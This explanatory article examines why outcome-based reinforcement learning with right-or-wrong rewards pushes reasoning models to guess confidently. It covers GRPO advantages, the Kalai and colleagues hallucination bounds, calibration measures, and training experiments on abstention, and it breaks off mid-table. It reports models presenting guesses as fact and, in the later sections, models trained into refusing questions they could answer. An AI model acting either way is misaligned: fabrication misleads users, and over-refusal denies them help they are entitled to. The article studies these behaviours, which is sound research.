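# Outcome-based reinforcement learning, confident guessing and hallucination in reasoning models

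## How reasoning models are trained and how hallucination is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers commonly train such models with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts at a problem and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The score, or reward, is outcome-based when it depends only on the final answer. Mathematics and programming suit this training because a program can compare an answer with a reference or run code against tests.

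A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as true. Language models hallucinated before reasoning models existed, and reasoning models still do. Outcome-based training may worsen the problem, because the usual reward gives no credit for admitting ignorance and so can favour a confident guess. The size of this effect depends partly on what the model learned before reinforcement learning, and the measured hallucination rate depends on what counts as a hallucination.

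### The stages of training

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train the base model to imitate example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning, and usually apply reinforcement learning last.

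The Chinese company DeepSeek published a fairly full account of this process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without supervised fine-tuning, because it hypothesized that human-written reasoning might limit what the model could find by itself. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek therefore began by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then used reinforcement learning, then more fine-tuning, and then a second round of reinforcement learning.

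According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the first round used only rewards based on rules that a program can check. The second round added rewards from learned models of human preference for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer use could lead the model to raise its score without getting better. Since R1's training mixed both kinds of reward, R1-Zero is the clearer case for studying the effect of an outcome-based reward alone.

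### One question through reinforcement learning

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) notes that "verifiable" here means much the same as "rule-based". For example, the question "How many positive divisors does 360 have?" has a verifiable answer, 24.

The model first samples several complete responses, known as rollouts. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question for R1-Zero, with 32 questions at each training step, which makes 512 rollouts. The model has to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program can extract it and compare it with 24. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form of the reward: 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference, 0 otherwise. A rollout that ends in 18 earns 0, and so does one that ends in "I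 don't know". A rollout that makes two mistakes which happen to cancel, and ends in 24, earns 1. (R1-Zero also had a format reward, with the same weight, for marking off the reasoning from the answer. It concerned layout, not content.)

The next step turns rewards into changes to the model. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had devised earlier for a mathematics model. GRPO scores each rollout against the others for the same question. If the group has G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

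Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage means that the rollout scored above the group's average, and a negative one means below, as *OR Else* (2026) puts it. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts end in 24. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. The update then makes the four correct rollouts more likely and the other twelve less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so a false step on the way to a right answer gains probability along with the answer.

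GRPO limits updates in two further ways. It clips the ratio between a rollout's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to move very far in one step, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to rare successes. If only one rollout in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87, more than twice what each correct rollout got when there were four. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a bias towards questions whose rollouts vary little in correctness. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division, but this gives less weight to rare successes on hard questions, which may be useful to learn from. If all 16 rollouts are wrong, or all are right, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The model then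 learns nothing from the question, and a variant called DAPO filters out questions on which no rollout succeeds. These later versions change the averaging, the clipping and the choice of questions, but *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that they still rely mainly on the final outcome.

RLVR therefore works on answers that the model already produces some of the time. R1-Zero's base model, for example, was already right in 15.6% of its attempts on AIME. *Sailing by the Stars* reports a finding that random and even incorrect rewards can substitute for correct ones when training models such as Qwen2.5-Math. This suggests that, at least for those models, part of the gain comes from abilities the base model already had.

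### What the model brings from pretraining

The base model also gives false answers, and there is a mathematical argument that some of them are unavoidable. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) begin *Why Language Models Hallucinate* with a small test in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, a model without long reasoning, to give Adam Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

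Their central result is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as classifying statements as valid or invalid. Imagine a classifier that receives a mixture, half of it valid statements from the training text and half of it errors drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can serve as this classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Writing |V| for the number of valid statements, the authors prove that

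generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives to those same statements.

The classifier can fail by accepting an error above the threshold or by rejecting a valid statement below it. In the first case, the error has probability 1/(2|E|) in the classifier's test, but the model generates it with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. In the second case, a calibrated model puts about the same share of its probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Valid statements can fill only a small part of that share, since there are |V| of them and each has probability of at most 1/|E|, so errors must make up the rest.

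For birthdays, |V|/|E| is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones ("I don't know" also counts as valid). Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not seen a person's birthday cannot work it out. The paper estimates how often this happens using an idea from Alan Turing. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item is not in the sample. The paper concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should err on at least about 20% of birthday facts. Country capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

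The "about" covers several correction terms. In the formal theorem the error rate is, with probability of at least 99%, no lower than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact appearing only once, and m is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. With 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the two middle terms together take away about one percentage point. With a million examples they take away about 12, and a 20% bound falls below 8% even before subtracting δ.

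The analysis assumes that the training data contain no errors. It also assumes that training questions come from the same distribution as the questions the model later faces, which the authors concede is unrealistic. Each fact has one correct answer, which is random, independent of the other facts and written in only one way. The authors expect more errors in real conditions than in this idealised setting. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work in *Nature*, reports that follow-up experiments largely support the relationship between hallucination, one-off facts and calibration.

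The theorem depends most on the assumption that δ is small. This is reasonable for a base model, because pretraining penalises a mismatch that could be reduced by rescaling the model's probabilities. The assumption need not hold after pretraining. A system that answered from a fixed database and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but its δ would be large. The theorem therefore explains why a model fills gaps with plausible details before reinforcement learning begins, but it does not show that the model must still do so afterwards.

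Models also make errors that don't come from missing facts. The same team asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute this to a poor model of the task, since DeepSeek-V3 receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, not as letters. R1 spells the word out in its chain of thought and gets the right answer. Longer reasoning can fix that kind of error, but it can't recover a birthday that the training data never contained.

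### Wrong answers, hallucinations and abstentions

Definitions of hallucination vary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the preprint by Kalai and colleagues, defines it narrowly as plausible but false statements. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* also includes output that is unsupported or that departs from the material the model was given. An older framework by Kalai and Vempala defines truth solely by the training source. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in that framework exactly when it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia.

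With the narrow definition, several outcomes remain that are easy to confuse:

- A wrong answer is any answer that fails to match the truth. "Probably 18, but I haven't checked" is a wrong answer to the divisor question.
- A hallucination presents the falsehood as true. "360 has 18 positive divisors" is both a wrong answer and a hallucination. Most graders do not separate the two, and count every wrong answer as a hallucination.
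- An abstention gives no specific answer, for example "I don't know". When the model would have answered correctly had it tried, this is over-abstention.
- An unanswerable question has no determinate answer. If someone asks how far a train has travelled in an hour and gives no speed, "the question does not give the speed" is a correct answer. "I don't know" is still an abstention, since it leaves open whether the answer exists.

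Benchmarks of short factual questions mostly avoid that last case. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test in which each question has a single, indisputable answer. A grader marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues describe the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible and does not attempt those it lacks confidence in.

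OpenAI reports SimpleQA results for two of its reasoning models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. The table shows these results as counts out of 100 questions, and the last three rows are calculated from them.

| Out of 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (accuracy rate) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong (error rate) | 26 | 75 |
| Abstained (abstention rate) | 52 | 1 |
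| Total | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |
| Correct, as a share of questions attempted | 22/48 = 46% | 24/99 = 24% |

The first three rates sum to 100%, so accuracy alone doesn't show how the remainder divides between errors and abstentions. o4-mini is slightly more accurate but makes nearly three times as many errors.

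"Hallucination rate" can mean either of the two error shares in the table. OpenAI uses the first, errors as a share of all questions. The second is errors as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it can be high even for a very accurate model. If a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, gets 5 wrong and never abstains, its hallucination rate is 5% by the first definition and 100% by the second. Both figures are valid, but rates based on different definitions are not comparable.

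According to *HalluLens* (2025), SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 questions, also has a combined score called the F-score, which is the harmonic mean of overall accuracy and accuracy on attempted questions. On the figures above, the F-score is about 0.30 for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 0.24 for o4-mini, although o4-mini has the higher overall accuracy.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Error counts do not show whether a model signalled uncertainty about its wrong answers. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. In an example that Kalai and colleagues borrow, rain should fall on about 70% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of it. A language model's confidence can be measured from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or from a number it states when asked. The two can disagree, so good calibration in one does not guarantee it in the other.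 Neither kind of calibration is quite the same as δ in the pretraining theorem, which compares probabilities at a single threshold.

To illustrate three common measures, suppose a model answers 20 questions. It states 90% confidence on ten of them and gets six right, and it states 60% confidence on the other ten and gets five right.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. An ECE of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin. For example, if two equal-sized bins have gaps of 30 and 10 points, ECE is 0.20.

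The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. An answer given at 90% costs 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Over the 20 answers the average is 0.295, and lower is better. (The same formula can serve as a training reward.)

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The example has 11 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which makes 99 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 30 pairs and the two tie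 in 49, so AUROC is 54.5/99, or about 0.55.

A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on another. Suppose the model had stated 60% and 50% instead of 90% and 60%. ECE would fall to zero and the Brier score to 0.245, but AUROC would stay at 0.55 because the order of the answers would not have changed. If the model had stated 55%, its overall accuracy, on every question, ECE would again be zero, but AUROC would fall to 0.5 and the stated confidence would not help a user choose which answers to trust.

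ECE also depends on which answers are included. *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean factual benchmark, calculates it from stated confidence on attempted questions only, to keep calibration separate from the tendency to refuse. A model can then improve its ECE by abstaining where its confidence is least reliable, so ECE should be reported with the abstention rate.

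## Why a right-or-wrong reward makes guessing the best policy

The usual RLVR reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Suppose a model would be right with probability p if it answered a question. Answering then earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average, while abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if p is only 0.001, and the two are equal when p is zero.

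Kalai and colleagues prove a general version, which they call Observation 1. A question has a finite set of plausible responses, some of which are abstentions. A grader gives every abstention 0 and every other response either 0 or 1, with at least one getting 1. The test-taker knows these rules but not which response is correct, so its beliefs form a probability distribution over the possible graders. Whatever those beliefs are, some other response always has a higher expected score than abstaining.

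The expected score of a response is the probability that it is correct, and abstaining scores zero. Under every possible grader, at least one of the n non-abstaining responses is correct, so their probabilities of being correct add up to at least 1. At least one of them must then have a probability of 1/n or more, which gives it a higher expected score than abstaining. For an unknown birthday, n is 365, so the best guess has at least a 1-in-365 chance of being correct.

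Kalai and colleagues call guessing a "dominant strategy" under this kind of scoring. A guess never scores less than an abstention, and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. If it has none, the two tie.

The proof applies however the model produces its answers. According to the OpenAI preprint, this includes models that search for information, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search fails to settle the question. Longer reasoning may raise p, but even an answer with a low p still earns a higher expected reward than an abstention.

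### A test of 100 questions

Suppose a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The table gives the average results of three policies.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 55 | 45 | 0 | 55 |
| Answer what it knows and half of the rest | 52.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 52.5 |
| Answer only what it knows | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

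Each additional guess adds 0.1 to the expected score, so the best policy is to guess every time. On average, the 50 guesses add five points and produce 45 false answers, which do not lower the score. The model that answers everything can't score below 50, and it scores exactly 50 only if all 50 guesses fail, which has a probability of about 0.5%.

A change in how a model generates its answers can have the same effect on the score. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-8B a limit of about 4,000 tokens per mathematics problem, and it usually ran out before it answered. When they cut the reasoning short and made the model answer, correct answers rose from 7.6% to 28.6% of problems, and wrong answers rose from 0.4% to 10.6%. The accuracy score reflects the gain of 21 percentage points but not the more than twentyfold increase in wrong answers.

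### How GRPO treats an abstention

In RLVR, the incentive to guess has to appear in the advantages that GRPO assigns to the model's rollouts, because the model does not calculate which policy is best.

The table shows three groups of eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The figures use the advantage formula from the previous section, with the number of rollouts as the divisor in the standard deviation, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025).

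| Group of eight | Each correct rollout | Each wrong rollout | Each abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstaining | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | none in group | 0 | 0 |
| 7 correct, 1 abstaining | +0.38 | none in group | −2.65 |

In the first group, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about +2.65, and each of the other seven gets about −0.38. GRPO therefore penalizes an honest "I don't know" as much as a fabricated answer.

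This favours guessing, even though fabricated answers also get a negative advantage, because the correct rollout is also an attempt. The advantages of the six attempts add up to about +0.76, and those of the two abstentions to −0.76. Anything the attempts have in common, such as committing to a specific answer, is therefore reinforced on balance, even though five of the six were wrong.

Chen and Li give a formula that makes this precise. They analyse Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. For any feature of a rollout, the expected push towards that feature is proportional to the covariance between the feature and the reward. Let the feature be "gives an answer". Every correct rollout has this feature, so with a right-or-wrong reward the covariance is

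P(correct) − P(correct) × (1 − P(abstain)) = P(correct) × P(abstain)

In the first group this is 1/8 × 2/8, or 1/32. It is positive whenever the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes abstains, and zero otherwise.

Some researchers write the reward as +1 for a correct answer and −1 for everything else. In GRPO, this produces the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a group with one abstention and one hallucination, which both earn −1 and therefore both get an advantage of zero. A penalty for wrong answers only helps if it doesn't also apply to abstentions.

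An abstention always gets the lowest available reward, so its advantage can be negative or zero but never positive. Developers would sometimes want this. In the third group, the model answers correctly seven times out of eight, so its single "I don't know" is a response to a question it can usually answer. GRPO strongly discourages that response, with an advantage of −2.65, which reduces over-abstention. The problem is that GRPO also discourages abstention when only one attempt in eight succeeds.

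### Questions the model cannot answer

When all eight rollouts fail, as in the second group, GRPO does not distinguish the six fabrications from the two abstentions, and it neither encourages nor discourages the fabrications.

How often this happens depends on the chance that a guess is right. If the model attempts the question in all eight rollouts of a group, and each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the group contains at least one correct answer about 57% of the time. That falls to about 8% when each attempt has a 1% chance, and to about 2% for a birthday guessed at random. The direct pressure to guess is therefore strongest on questions the model sometimes gets right, and nearly disappears on those it almost never does.

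Guessing does the most damage on questions the model has almost no chance of answering correctly. Right-or-wrong rewards increase hallucination on these questions only if the habit of answering generalises from questions where guessing is sometimes rewarded. This is plausible because the same parameters produce the answers to both kinds of question, but it does not follow from the reward alone.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, analyse a related case in which wrong answers earn a penalty and abstentions earn 0. If the model has a separate adjustable parameter for each question, its decision on each one settles close to the best choice. If the questions share parameters, a drift on some of them can spread to the others. In their setting, the model drifts towards abstaining and stops answering questions it can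 still solve. With a right-or-wrong reward, the model would drift towards answering. This drift could spread in the same way from difficult questions to impossible ones, although their results do not show this.

The effect of rewarding a lucky rollout also depends on the kind of question. A lucky rollout on a mathematics problem may contain a method that works on other problems, while one on an obscure birthday contains only a date. The model may learn that date if the same question comes up again in training, but only the tendency to name a date can carry over to questions about other people's birthdays.

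### The best policy and the learned policy

Observation 1 identifies the policy with the highest expected score, but it does not show that training will reach that policy, or how quickly. Che and colleagues prove that training can fail to reach the optimal policy when errors are penalized. A rational agent would still answer whenever its chance of being right was high enough, but gradient-based training can produce a model that refuses almost everything.

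A right-or-wrong reward can directly affect abstention only if the model sometimes abstains during training, and it may never do so. If a group contains no abstentions, there is nothing to compare with the attempts, and the covariance above is zero. For example, if a model always attempts competition mathematics, training on those problems produces no "I don't know" responses to suppress. Any loss of abstention on factual questions would have to come indirectly, through other changes that training makes to the model. A reward for abstaining would have the same difficulty, since it could not reinforce something the model never did.

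The pressure can also be weak even when it exists. Chen and Li describe a simplified learner with two quantities: a, the probability that it attempts a problem, and q, the probability that an attempt succeeds. With a right-or-wrong reward these change over time as

da/dt = a(1 − a)q and dq/dt = κaq(1 − q)

where κ sets how fast the learner's problem-solving improves compared with its willingness to attempt. The first equation means that the log-odds of attempting rise at rate q. At first they rise ten times as fast on a problem with a 10% success rate as on one with a 1% success rate. (Ordinary GRPO narrows this gap, since it gives rare successes more weight.) Training runs are finite, so abstention may survive on questions where success is very rare.

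The second equation gives an argument for the right-or-wrong reward, because the factor a means that skill improves only through attempts. Chen and Li show that if a and q both start strictly between 0 and 1, both approach 1, so the learner ends up attempting and solving every problem. Wrong guesses are then a temporary side effect of practice, and penalising them can stop a weak learner from practising at all. Chen and Li's own method trains with the right-or-wrong reward and afterwards selects which answers to show to users.

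This argument works best for problems that a model can learn to solve, because it assumes that q can rise to 1. That is reasonable for much of school mathematics, but not for a fact that appears nowhere in the training data. The model keeps attempting questions about such facts without becoming more accurate.

### Giving an answer and sounding confident

A right-or-wrong reward favours giving an answer, but it does not favour a confident tone. Suppose someone's birthday is 30 September and the checker reads only the final answer. These responses would earn the following rewards:

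| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| "30 September." | 1 |
| "This is only a guess, but 30 September." | 1 |
| "Sometime in autumn." | 0 |
| "Which person of that name do you mean?" | 0 |
| "I don't know." | 0 |

The first two responses earn the same reward, and both would earn 0 if the date were wrong. So a model can guess and admit that it is guessing without lowering its reward.

The reward does favour specific answers. If a question asks for a date, "Sometime in autumn" may be true and all the model has grounds to say, but it gets no reward. The OpenAI preprint makes a similar point about exams, where bluffs tend to be specific because a vague answer gets no marks. Asking for clarification also gets no reward, even when a user would prefer it to a guess.

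Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that this kind of reward "incentivizes overconfident guessing". That is accurate if "overconfident" means answering despite a low chance of being right, but the reward table does not explain overconfidence in the sense of claiming more certainty than the evidence supports. Yet in their experiments, a model trained on correctness alone did overstate its confidence when asked to state it as a number, even though training had never scored that number.

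The confident tone must therefore have some other source. It may come from the pretraining text, where people usually write down an answer because they know it, and so state it without hedging. The required format may contribute, since a box that holds only the final answer has no room for a caveat. Suppressing "I don't know" might also weaken other expressions of doubt, if the model produces them in similar ways. The training algorithm can also inflate confidence, separately from the reward for guessing.

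### From benchmark scores to training rewards

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on evaluations rather than reinforcement learning. In their account, most influential benchmarks give no credit for abstaining, and developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and training algorithms. Methods that make a model guess more score higher, so developers are more likely to adopt them. Evaluations therefore encourage guessing indirectly, and OpenAI says in its summary of the work that they "do not directly cause hallucinations".

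In a talk on the paper, co-author Santosh Vempala makes the stronger claim that post-training, meaning the stages after pretraining, penalises "I don't know" as heavily as errors. His evidence is that current evaluations treat the two alike. That shows how people grade finished models, but a developer could train a model with one scoring rule and test it with another.

The argument extends to reinforcement learning only if the training reward is itself a grader of the kind in Observation 1. In RLVR it usually is. Damani and colleagues point out that the standard reward scores a lucky guess as high as a correct answer the model knew, and an abstention as low as an error. The incentive to guess then acts on the model's parameters at each update and does not depend on a developer's choice between finished models.

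This step applies only to the part of training that uses a right-or-wrong reward. DeepSeek-R1's second round of reinforcement learning also included rewards from models of human preference, which could favour or penalise an honest "I don't know". In the published guidelines for its models, OpenAI says it is better to express uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. A reward based on those guidelines would score abstentions and errors differently. Applying Observation 1 to a released model therefore requires knowing what other rewards were used to train it.

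### Hallucinations as "shameless guesses"

The blogger Scott Alexander gives a popular version of the incentive argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*. He objects to the word "hallucination" because it makes false statements by AI systems look like madness or an incomprehensible malfunction, and he compares them to students' guesses in exams. Students who don't know an answer will guess on a multiple-choice question, but very few will invent an essay about the cotton gin, because being caught would be humiliating. He argues that language models have no such shame, so they guess even when the odds are terrible.

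Shame acts as a penalty for wrong answers. A one-in-a-million chance of a better mark is worth taking if a wrong answer has no penalty, but not if it is embarrassing. The OpenAI preprint likewise suggests that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty from life outside school, where mistakes have consequences. Both explanations attribute the model's false answers to scoring that doesn't penalize errors, and neither assumes that its reasoning has failed.

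Alexander, however, places the learning mainly in pretraining. He says that a model's whole training consists of guessing the next token, with correct guesses rewarded and incorrect ones unpunished. This describes pretraining poorly, because the pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model puts nearly all its probability on "Smith" and the name is "Jones", the loss is large. The model does best when its probabilities match how often each name occurs, so the loss does not favour overconfidence.

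Alexander's description fits RLVR much better, since a wrong answer there is penalised no more than an abstention. He says that models begin by hallucinating all the time and that companies then use post-training to reduce it. Kalai and colleagues agree that several post-training methods reduce hallucination. But RLVR is also part of post-training, and its usual reward favours answering over abstaining, so one stage of post-training can work against another.

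Alexander also claims that models are aware, in some sense, that they are guessing, citing researchers who have seen internal features related to deception become active while a model hallucinates. He does not call the false statements lies, because a model giving its best available guess is not quite lying. The incentive argument does not depend on models being aware that they are guessing, since a right-or-wrong reward favours answering at any p above zero, whether or not the model has an internal estimate of p. Awareness matters more for repairs, because a model can learn to abstain on the right questions only if its internal state is different when it is guessing.

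## Training experiments on whether models stop saying "I don't know"

If a right-or-wrong reward discourages abstention, a model should say "I don't know" less often after reinforcement learning. Testing this requires comparing the same model before and after this training, with no other training in between. Only some published comparisons do this. In others, the models also differ in their fine-tuning, and some comparisons count only correct answers, so they do not separate errors from abstentions.

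### Four models trained on solvable problems

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four open models on competition mathematics and measured how often each abstained before and after training. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B were base models, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already been trained to follow instructions. (The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters.) The training set was DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 problems with known answers, and the reward was the usual one, based only on whether the answer was correct.

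The team used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO derives. In PPO, a second model, the critic, predicts the reward, and the advantage is the actual reward minus that prediction, whereas GRPO compares a group of rollouts. Wherever the critic predicts some chance of success, an "I don't know" gets a negative advantage, so PPO favours guessing much as GRPO does.

The test used three sets of unanswerable questions. UMWP supplied 600 math word problems that people had labelled unanswerable, and SelfAware 1,032 questions such as where all aliens are located. For the third set, the team used OpenAI's o3-mini to make 246 competition problems from DeepScaleR unanswerable. The model edited each problem in one of five ways: removing a necessary condition, making one vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something the problem never mentions, or deleting the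 question itself. It selected the type of edit and could decline if none was plausible.

In one of the original problems, someone writes consecutive positive integers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number, which is 7. The edited version leaves out the starting number, so the problem no longer has a single answer. The integers could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

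All four models abstained less after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on UMWP (the share of unanswerable problems to which it replied "I don't know") fell from 0.30 to 0.08, and the other three models finished at 0.01 or below. But the models already answered most unanswerable questions before training, when their average refusal rates were between 0 and 0.2. The paper's headline claim that training can reduce refusal by more than 80% therefore refers to a proportional fall from a low starting rate.

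Every question came with an instruction to put "I don't know" in the answer box if the model did not know the answer. The models stopped abstaining even though they were explicitly allowed to, which makes the result more striking. However, the instruction also makes abstentions more likely during training, and without it there might have been none on mathematics problems for the reward to suppress. Since every problem in the ordinary training set was solvable, the models may also have learned to ignore the instruction.

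The scoring counted only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the box as a refusal, so it would have counted "cannot be determined" as an answer.

The test sets are also limited because they measure whether a model notices a defective question. A model can notice that a problem lacks a starting number by reasoning about the problem, but it needs some estimate of its own knowledge to decline to give an unknown person's birthday. SelfAware comes closer to testing this second ability, but nobody knows the answers to many of its questions.

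### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with edited, unanswerable ones. On these, the reward was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else. The table compares each model after ordinary training with the same model after training on the mixture. AMC23 is a set of 40 solvable competition problems.

| Model | Refusal on UMWP | Refusal on SelfAware | Accuracy on AMC23 |
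|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.57 → 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 → 0.79 | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.15 → 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.47 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's loss of 0.07 on AMC23 amounts to about three problems. Its score also fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but did not fall on MATH-500, which is harder. These losses are small for such a large change in refusal.

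The smallest model barely changed its behaviour on unanswerable mathematics, although its AMC23 score fell by 0.10. To reach a refusal rate of about 0.9, it needed 30% of its training problems to be unanswerable, possibly because it almost never abstained at the start and so gave the new reward few refusals to reinforce. Larger shares reduced accuracy more in other models. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 0.55 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.36 to 0.25 for Llama.

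Some of these drawbacks may come from faulty training data. Two authors checked a random sample of edited problems and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct, so about one in eight was faulty. If a faulty edit left the problem solvable, training rewarded the model for refusing a problem it could have solved. The check was uncertain because many problems are at olympiad level. The reviewers' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.519, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

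The refusal rate of 0.99 on SelfAware could mean that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, or that they learned to refuse factual questions in general. The authors see it as evidence of the first, since the training data contained only mathematics. But their solvable test sets contain mathematics and some physics, with no general factual questions. A model that refused every factual question would therefore score 1.00 on SelfAware, and none of the other tests would reveal the problem.

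Later studies give mixed results for this remedy:

- Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, reused the same data with a model of 3 billion parameters, at a share of about 30% unanswerable. They first fine-tuned the model on examples of good abstentions, and their reward also paid for saying what information was missing. They report better abstention with performance on answerable questions preserved.
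- *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that training two base models to refuse unanswerable questions did not harm their other abilities.
- *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports slight gains on hard mathematics after training on problems with missing premises. Its measure is whether at least one of eight attempts succeeds, which can hide some extra refusals.
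- *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports failures in models that search for information. Adding unanswerable questions led one model to refuse 52.2% of the time when reinforcement learning started from scratch. When a round of fine-tuning came first, the model went on answering questions that had no answer.

The right share of unanswerable questions therefore seems to depend on the model and the task, so a share that works for one 7B model on mathematics may not work for other models or tasks.

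### Training on factual questions

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the same reward on factual questions. They used GRPO to train two instruction-following models on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of search queries. Every question has a known answer, so an abstention reflects the model's own lack of knowledge. Before training, the team prompted the models to abstain when uncertain. The table gives percentages of questions and includes results on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the team did not use in training.

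| Model and test set | Stage | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NQ | Before | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 |
| | After | 37.0 | 0.0 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BioASQ | Before | 43.2 | 21.8 | 35.0 |
| | After | 60.7 | 0.0 | 39.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NQ | Before | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 |
| | After | 56.3 | 0.0 | 43.7 |

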